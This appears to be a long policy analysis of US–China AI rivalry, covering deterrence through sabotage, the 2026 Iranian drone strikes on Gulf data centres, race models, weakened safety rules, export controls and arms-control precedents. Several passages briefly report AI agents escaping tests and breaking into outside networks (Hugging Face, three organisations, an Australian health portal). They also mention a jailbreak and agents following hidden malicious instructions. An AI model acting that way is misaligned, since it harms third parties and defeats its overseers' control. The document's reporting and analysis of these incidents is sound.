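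Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to be open would warn other states. Stuxnet provides some evidence that sabotage can buy time, but none that it makes a government give up.

### What would provoke an attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a threshold called an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. But automation can increase gradually, as in Schelling's example of a child wading into the water. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. Current practice doesn't meet the threshold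 of full automation, but an outsider would struggle to tell when it did.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague thresholds can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because any government would recognise an attack on its grid as hostile, whereas companies train AI models every day and most people regard this as legitimate business.

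The state making the threat must also be willing to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the vague American nuclear threat could deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, especially when leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again to avoid permanent inferiority.

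Delaney tried to put numbers on these doubts, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage:

| Step in the argument | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | About 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

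Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%. As Delaney acknowledges, the steps also affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. The 25% figure is an informed guess, but it illustrates how someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

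Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while watching each other closely and making their own systems harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Under MAIM, by contrast, states would leave their data centres exposed, preferably in remote places where an attack would kill few people.

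The choice between resilience and a permanent threat of attack depends largely on how suddenly one side could pull ahead. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive through many small steps and to help much more in some fields than in others. If so, neither side would face a single moment of defeat, and resilience looks safer. If one side could instead gain a decisive lead within months, well-protected data centres would leave the other with few options short of war.

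### The drone strikes of 1 March 2026

Iran carried out the first wartime strikes on commercial data centres, in a conflict that had little to do with superintelligence. When the war began on 28 February 2026, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries. Before sunrise on 1 March, its Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. A third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning.

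Amazon confirmed structural damage and power failures, and water from fire-suppression systems damaged more equipment. People in the Emirates lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery services. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that Amazon's data centres there were still not working normally on 11 March. The company urged customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions.

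Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards attacked the data centres to identify what they were doing for the enemy's military and intelligence services. RUSI thinks Iran very probably hit the two Emirati sites on purpose, because its drones are accurate enough to hit buildings that large. It is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. Iranian state media said the Guards had targeted it for supporting American operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, and Just Security leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. Iran's statement is weak evidence of intent, because Iran had an obvious reason to claim an accidental hit as a success.

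RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings. The strikes could serve other purposes, because they threatened the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest and caused outages that made people far from any military base feel the effects of the war. Afterwards the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Iran later threatened 18 American companies.

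Iran's strikes took place in an open war, after it had already come under attack, and nothing suggests that it was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. The strikes were therefore not a test of mutual assured AI malfunction, and they are very weak evidence of whether the United States or China would attack the other's data centres in peacetime.

### Whether the data centres were lawful targets

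Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. An army must be using that particular building or planning to use it, so a contract between the army and Amazon isn't enough. According to the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must presume that the building is civilian. Iran's stated reason therefore counts against it, because an attacker must establish what a building is for before striking and can't strike to find out.

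There is no public evidence that any armed forces were using the three damaged sites, although the American military uses Amazon's cloud and, according to RUSI, runs its Maven targeting system there. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on military premises, but an official can authorise exceptions. According to Just Security, if the military used the Gulf sites at all, it was more likely to run AI close to the fighting, which reduces delays, than to store data. If no armed forces were using the sites or planning to, the strikes were illegal.

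If armed forces were using a data centre, the whole building became a military target, and the attacker had to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. The United States and Israel don't count damage to civilian servers inside a targeted building as civilian harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does. The American interpretation would make it easier for Iran to justify destroying an American company's servers. Under either view, losing access to a bank account doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Just Security reached no final judgment on the strikes because too few of the facts are public.

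### Placing AI infrastructure in other countries

The Emirates and Bahrain had not started the war with Iran, but they hosted American companies' data centres. Other host countries could end up in the same position. An attacker can shut down a large cluster without destroying its chips by damaging cooling systems, transformers or generators. The Emirates could promise Washington to keep chips from smugglers, but could not guarantee their safety from bombing. Brookings warns that reinforced buildings, jammers and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

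The risk depends on what a data centre does. Services that answer users' questions respond faster when the computers are nearby, which is a good reason to build in the Gulf. In an emergency, a cloud company can move many of these services to another region. Training doesn't have to happen near users, and a large training cluster is slow and costly to replace, so there is a stronger case for putting it somewhere safer. Brookings adds that if too much American AI infrastructure ends up abroad, host governments could use it as leverage, and the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend it.

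Many governments want important data to stay within their borders, but keeping it there would have prevented Amazon's customers from following its advice to move services abroad. Ukraine has kept digital public services running under Russian bombardment with the help of foreign data centres. A country that does the same must trust both the foreign government and the company that owns the building.

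Countries that host foreign data centres may also know little about the operators' customers. The Israeli military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off the unit responsible in 2025. Such use could make an ordinary data centre a military target, although an attack on a neutral country would raise further legal questions. Just Security suggests keeping military and civilian computing apart. South Korea has a separate military data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

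The strikes do not seem to have changed Washington's plans for the Gulf, since it loosened its controls on chip exports to the Emirates four months later. RUSI noted that the cheap energy and state money that had attracted data centres to the region were still there. It urged governments to find out which essential services depend on which data centres, which most do not know. In August, Brookings began a nine-month project on which AI work can safely be done abroad. Funding comes from the charitable arm of Google, which has data centres in the Gulf.

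Companies now have a good reason to reinforce or disperse their data centres even if they have no interest in superintelligence. These measures would also make an AI project harder for a rival government to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to be open, as a sign of hostile intent. Since March 2026, protection alone has been much weaker evidence of such intent.

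## What rivalry has done to AI safety rules, 2023–2026

Besides sabotaging a rival's AI project, a government can try to get ahead by requiring fewer tests and reports from its own developers and weakening the conditions for releasing a model. Theorists warned more than a decade ago that rivalry could weaken safety rules in this way. Governments have since written, delayed and dropped enough of these rules that the warning can be compared with what happened.

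### A model in which rivals cut safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

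A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two states have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 1. The weaker state gets nothing from its rival's success, so it would give up every precaution if that could win the race. Without precautions, its score would be 1.0. To stay ahead, the stronger state must limit its safety level to 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4, so it wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

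At an enmity of 0.5, the stronger state can choose a safety level of 0.8. To overtake it, the weaker state would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, which would make winning worth just under 0.4. Letting the stronger state win is worth slightly more, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the weaker state has no reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. A longer lead also helps, and if the stronger state were ahead by 1 or more, it could take every precaution at either level of enmity.

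Surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when states know more about capabilities. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 2, enmity is 1, and neither state knows any capability, including its own. Starting from total safety, a state that gives up one percentage point of safety raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it already had an even chance of winning, so the cut also raises its chance of causing a disaster by half a point. The gain and loss cancel out, and both states stay safe. If each state knows only its own capability, the average risk of disaster is 33%. If both capabilities are public, it is 42%, because closely matched states give up almost all safety.

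Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions when enmity is low and capability counts for little. In those cases, public information can be safer than private information. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck, so the state with the higher score is likely but not certain to win. In this model, public information is less dangerous than private information unless a small lead makes winning almost certain. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the harm done when they learn they are close. Ignorance can also start a race. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

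Inspections and published test results that show whether a rival is keeping its promises therefore also show how close it is.

The 2013 model is much simpler than real AI development. Each team makes one decision, and there is one finish line. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but in reality a developer in second place could cause one too. The model has no regulator, and the teams can't make agreements and verify them. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Months of testing before a release would, but reporting an incident takes only a few people a few days.

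*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when two states would do better to pause than to race. In its model, each state either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under the 2013 payoffs with an enmity of 1, an even race is worth 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 to each state. If each values a world without superintelligence at 0.6, both prefer a joint pause. But a state that raced while the other paused could expect 0.85, so neither could safely pause without a way to check that the other had paused too.

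*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brought a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning. In the planned tests, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

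In an unplanned analysis, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. The effect of falling behind was less certain, since it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The results suggest that people respond more to what a rival has just done than to the size of the danger. However, a laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, and in this one the setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

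### Whether giving up rules buys a lead

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments have adopted a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice": each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove, so a country should win first and regulate later. This assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty release takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are wrong.

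The evidence is best on how long a lead lasts. On a public leaderboard where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In 2024, private investors put $109 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI.

These figures also suggest that regulation doesn't decide who leads. Chinese developers closed much of the gap while their government required them to register algorithms and pass security assessments, which American developers did not have to do. Europe was already far behind when its AI Act came into force in August 2024. Chips, money and researchers explain much more of the ranking than safety rules do.

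A leaderboard may not show differences on the hardest tasks, though, and Chinese developers caught up partly by copying. A lead of a few months might also matter far more than it did in 2025 if AI comes to do most AI research. Abiri's argument about whether regulation slows innovation is also weaker, because much of the research on that question concerns environmental rules, and a car maker facing an emissions limit is in a different position from a developer waiting for permission to release a model.

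One argument for regulation is also weaker when rivals catch up quickly. If a rival will have the same dangerous ability within months, a testing requirement in one country protects that country mainly from its own companies. Abiri answers that racing gives everyone the dangerous abilities sooner.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a large lead so that it could use part of it to work on safety. In the 2013 model, the stronger state's safety level rises with its lead, which partly supports him. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed both that China would not attack before it lost and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety.

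They expect a race to leave less time for alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and to make the rivals more secretive about it. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, but warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

### Europe's delay and its first investigations

In June 2026 the European Union postponed part of its AI Act. Developers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, were supposed to meet its requirements from 2 August 2026. They now have until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a product such as a medical device or a toy.

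The Council of the EU's announcement (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*) called this a step towards "a more competitive European Union". It mentions no rival state, but it cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which compared Europe unfavourably with the United States and China. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a more practical reason, which was to get the necessary standards and support in place first. Members approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

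Economic rivalry probably contributed to the EU's delay, but without finished standards, companies would have struggled to comply in August 2026 whatever China or the United States did. Fear of losing a race to build the most powerful AI seems to have mattered little, because the EU did not postpone the rules for the largest general-purpose models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU also gave its AI Office the power to carry out inspections and fine companies up to 5% of their average daily turnover for as long as a violation continues. However, most companies that make these models are American, so strict rules for them place relatively little burden on European industry.

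Some critics think the EU changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the AI Act excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said they had only given the EU more time.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission asked both companies for information. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act's rules for large models covered these incidents, because the Act exempts research.

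Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. People familiar with the plans said the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so enforcement could hurt Europe's trade. As of early December, the Commission still planned to proceed but had not opened a case or fined anyone.

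### American rules and the argument from China

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and said its "onerous" requirements would threaten American technological leadership. This is the clearest case of a government dropping a safety rule in the name of rivalry, but there was also a domestic motive. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, partly because it said the order imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

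Trump's allies then turned to state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to keep the United States from losing to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Senators in both parties regularly talked about beating China, so evidently not all of them thought this required eliminating state laws.

In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing new ones.

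Rivalry looks more like a justification than a cause in this dispute. Companies would have ordinary reasons to dislike dozens of different state laws even if China had no AI industry. But an argument about national survival is more persuasive than one about compliance costs. Abiri quotes OpenAI telling the government in 2025 that state rules could "undermine" national security, and Google asking, on the same grounds, for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

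The federal government later obtained some voluntary commitments of its own. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards are set.

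Rivalry did not prevent this agreement, but it may have kept the terms light. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. No Chinese company has to match the American commitments, but the accord spreads the burden among the leading American developers, so none of them loses ground to the others by hiring an auditor.

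### What China relaxed and what it kept

China began regulating chatbots earlier than the United States. In April 2023 it published draft rules for generative AI. The final version, issued that July, was much milder. Abiri reports that it dropped a general requirement for advance approval and an accuracy requirement that developers could not realistically have met. It kept security assessments, algorithm registration and the requirement that content reflect "core socialist values".

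The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Rivalry is a plausible reason for Beijing's softening of the draft, which came nine months after the first American chip controls, while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. But this is not proven, because Chinese officials don't debate their rules in public and may also have been responding to a weak economy.

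The Chinese government relaxed the procedures that would have slowed its developers most but kept political control over their products' output. The surviving rules are poor evidence that China puts safety ahead of speed, because a company can train a chatbot to avoid forbidden political topics without making it any less useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

### The order against two Anthropic models

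In June 2026 the US government used export-control law in response to a suspected safety failure in an American model. A researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the jailbreak was in Claude Fable 5, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says it was in Claude Mythos 5.

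On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States. American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

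BIS did not publish its letter, and the people involved disagreed about what had happened. Anthropic called the matter a narrow misunderstanding and said that models already on the market could do the same things. At least one security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research and disputed that it was a jailbreak. A group of cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse the order. According to one news report, based on a single source, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

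On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The suspension ended a few days later, less than three weeks after it began.

If the jailbreak was dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one, but the order did not require Anthropic to fix the safeguards or to keep Americans from using the models. It protected Americans from other Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. The concern about safety may well have been real, but the remedy came from the contest with China. BIS used a law designed to keep technology from foreigners, so officials had to treat a problem with the product as a problem with its customers' nationality.

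Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government might apply in such cases. It could restrict a model only if that model lets an adversary do something other available models don't. Or it could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, whatever else is available. The narrower test spares companies pointless restrictions, but officials may not find the evidence until the ability has spread and it is too late to act. The broader test is easier to apply but could cover nearly every frontier model. The government has not said which test it used in June.

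The order also exposed a gap in what the government can control. Anthropic could switch off its models because they run on computers it controls. Reddie points out that open-weight models, which their developers can't recall, have escaped export restrictions. The government could therefore act against a model whose developer monitors its users, but not against a downloaded Chinese model with weaker safeguards. Some American customers moved to DeepSeek during the suspension, so the order may have made their AI use less safe.

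### Tests of a rival's models

Governments have also begun testing models from rival countries. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was Biden's AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration told CAISI to check Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with several American ones.

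Besides the jailbreaking results described earlier, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks, a risk for anyone who lets such an agent read email. It also found that the American models performed better, that one of them was cheaper to use for similar results, and that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives more often. Lutnick used the findings to claim that American AI dominated and to warn against relying on foreign AI.

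The tests served both safety and competition. A hospital choosing a model needs to know whether an attacker can take it over, and that information is useful even from a biased source. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models, so other researchers can repeat the tests. But the tests also compared prices, which has little to do with preventing harm, and a commerce secretary who wants foreigners to buy American models is not a neutral judge of Chinese ones.

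CAISI also tests American models before release, under agreements with their developers, and has examined what some of them can do without their safeguards. Its warnings about Chinese models would be more convincing if it tested every country's models the same way and published comparable results. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory came closer to this in July 2025, when it tested Chinese and American models together for risks including cyberattacks and deception. It concluded that none had crossed its most serious danger thresholds. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so that conclusion is now out of date.

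### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but, according to Abiri, made no firm commitment except to meet again. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, which did not require either government to give up anything it was known to want.

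In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake, though, like the hotline of 1963, it doesn't limit what either side builds. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake this for a state attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain. The hacks of that summer had made such a case plausible. It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place or produced anything.

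Explaining an incident may also reveal how capable a company's unreleased models are. A government that fears falling behind will be reluctant to reveal this, and may use the channel only for accidents the other side has already noticed.

Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to limit AI development fail. Whichever country built the most advanced AI first would then be more likely to know how to control it. But some safety research also makes models more useful, so each government would want to decide which findings to share.

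### French, UN and British proposals

Other governments have tried to bring more countries into an agreement. On 9 November 2026 France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

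Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. Bloomberg had reported a few days earlier that Trump told foreign leaders he opposed "any form of robust regulation". A UN framework without American support could still set standards for other countries, but it would not bind the United States, which has authority over most of the leading developers.

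On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so the talks will include both. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI law, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. British companies may therefore not face binding rules until the United States and China agree on some.

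## What the record predicts for AI safety rules

Earlier contests over reactors, computers and aircraft can help predict which AI safety rules will succeed. Writers on AI most often turn to nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Hatz argues, against critics who say nuclear technology and AI differ too much to compare, that the differences can be useful because they show which old remedies won't work for AI.

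### Where the comparison with the past is weak

Companies build frontier models, mostly with private money, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and a president could stop testing bombs without persuading shareholders. This difference weakens predictions drawn from superpower treaties, in which governments owned what they were limiting. It matters less for predictions drawn from the reactor trade or the Western embargo, since private firms lobbied against those rules or evaded them. Companies can also obstruct treaties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets.

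An AI model is also much easier to copy than a reactor. A supplier that regrets selling a reactor can withhold fuel, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The history of nuclear suppliers is therefore a poor guide to controlling models. It is a better guide to controlling chips, which come from a few factories, though inspectors would find them harder to detect than uranium because chips aren't radioactive.

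The overlap between civilian and military AI is probably the most serious difference. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but they are few, so states could tolerate intensive inspections. Drones and cyber weapons are also hard to tell apart from their civilian counterparts, but the technology is widely used. The paper calls this combination a "dead zone", where almost no arms control agreements have emerged. AI seems to belong in this category, so the success of nuclear inspections is weak evidence that AI inspections would succeed.

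Finally, the United States and China trade far more with each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that at their September 2026 summit they discussed AI alongside tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and Chinese purchases of American coal. Each side has more ways to punish the other short of war, and more to offer in a bargain. The Cold War embargo is therefore a poor guide to how long Washington will maintain a control that China will make concessions to remove, and the aircraft dispute, with its tariffs and truces, is a better one.

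### How famous cases can mislead

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its model partly because no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers successfully verifying agreements. Readers can learn from that record how these agreements work, but not how often rivals reach them.

If 10 of 50 dangerous incidents with new technologies led to agreements between rivals, the true rate is one fifth. But if all 10 of those incidents became famous and only 5 of the other 40 did, a historian who studies the famous incidents will find a rate of two thirds. India's nuclear test of 1974 and the Cuban missile crisis are famous partly because governments acted afterwards. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people but led to no new inspections.

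Studying every case of a given kind, as Vaynman and Volpe tried to do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The same few great powers appear in many of their cases, so the 24 technologies are not independent tests.

Six predictions still seem reasonable. They cover the years to the end of 2031, and the percentages are judgments, not calculations.

### Rules that also hinder the rival will pass faster

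People who worry about safety provide most of the support for a rule that binds only domestic developers, while a rule that also hinders a rival gains support from people who want to win. The best precedent is the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration had several aims in negotiating it, including stability and an advantage over the Soviet Union.

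The American presidential order that made developers share their safety tests lasted fifteen months, while the main chip controls on China have survived a change of president. Presidents can also impose export controls without Congress, so that power may not explain why export controls move faster than safety rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) think lawmakers in both the United States and China have retreated from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind.

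There is also evidence against the prediction. Europe kept its rules for the largest models, and California passed a safety law that does little to hinder China. Controls on a rival can stall when they cost domestic companies sales. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had delayed restricting certain Nvidia chips. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

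Confidence in this prediction is about 75% for the United States and China, and lower for Europe, which has less of a lead to protect. A federal law requiring AI testing would count against the prediction if it passed while Washington was loosening its chip controls.

### Activity will move to whatever a rule leaves out

Companies and governments compare what they would give up by obeying a rule with what it would take to get around it. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that spending on these ships stayed down for more than a decade while the great powers kept building other arms.

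The American chip controls have had similar effects since 2022. Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the limits, and Chinese developers rented chips abroad when they couldn't buy them.

Such rules can still be useful when some of the activity they stop moves elsewhere. If a rule stops 100 units of activity and 60 reappear, it has still cut the total by 40, and what reappears is often slower or more expensive. The naval treaties saved a good deal of money even though they didn't prevent a war.

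Confidence in this prediction is above 90%, because it requires only ordinary commercial motives and has held in very different periods. It would be wrong about the latest chip rule if Chinese developers lost most of their rented computing after the February 2027 deadline and growth in smuggling, small clusters and data centres inside the United States replaced none of it.

### Exporters will keep safety conditions weak until an accident

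Exporters that fear losing sales keep their safety conditions weak. Reactor suppliers did this until India's nuclear test led them to agree on minimum conditions. AI exporters seem to be at that earlier stage, since neither American chip deals nor Chinese loans usually require buyers to test models or report incidents.

An accident is much less certain to produce a common minimum. Baker and colleagues cite the attacks of September 2001 and the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that severe threats can bring quick cooperation, even between rivals. But these cases are famous, so they may not be representative. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Exporters have not agreed on any minimum since.

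A worse accident might change their minds if its cause were clear to everyone. Nobody doubted that India had set off a nuclear explosion, but if an AI agent shut down a hospital, its developer could blame the hospital's software.

There is perhaps an 80% chance that exporters will keep their conditions weak until a serious accident, and a 50% chance that such an accident would lead to a common minimum standard within three years. The chance of both is therefore 40%. If, before such an accident, Washington or Beijing required foreign buyers to test for dangerous abilities, the first prediction would be wrong. If three years passed after an undisputed accident without a common standard, that would count against the second.

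### Rivals will agree on warnings before limits

States can promise to exchange warnings without giving up a lead or even agreeing on who is ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their long-range missiles. Other limits can come sooner, though. The two countries agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than two months after the hotline agreement.

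AI diplomacy has started in the same order. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical words in which the White House and China's State Council announced the incident channel after the September summit. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

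The channel may not work even after both sides have announced it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

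Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). This exchange would go further than a hotline but fall short of a limit.

Confidence in this prediction is about 95%, largely because the first step has already happened and neither government has proposed to the other a specific limit on its own models. The prediction would be wrong if they agreed on a binding limit before the channel was working.

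### Armed forces will stay exempt longest

Inspections of military sites reveal the secrets governments most want to keep. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman point out that visits to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets for a later attack.

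Most AI laws already exempt military uses, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty. The naval treaties are a counterexample, because they limited warships and left merchant ships alone. Governments could restrict battleships without affecting cargo ships because the two look nothing alike, but armed forces often use the same AI models as everyone else.

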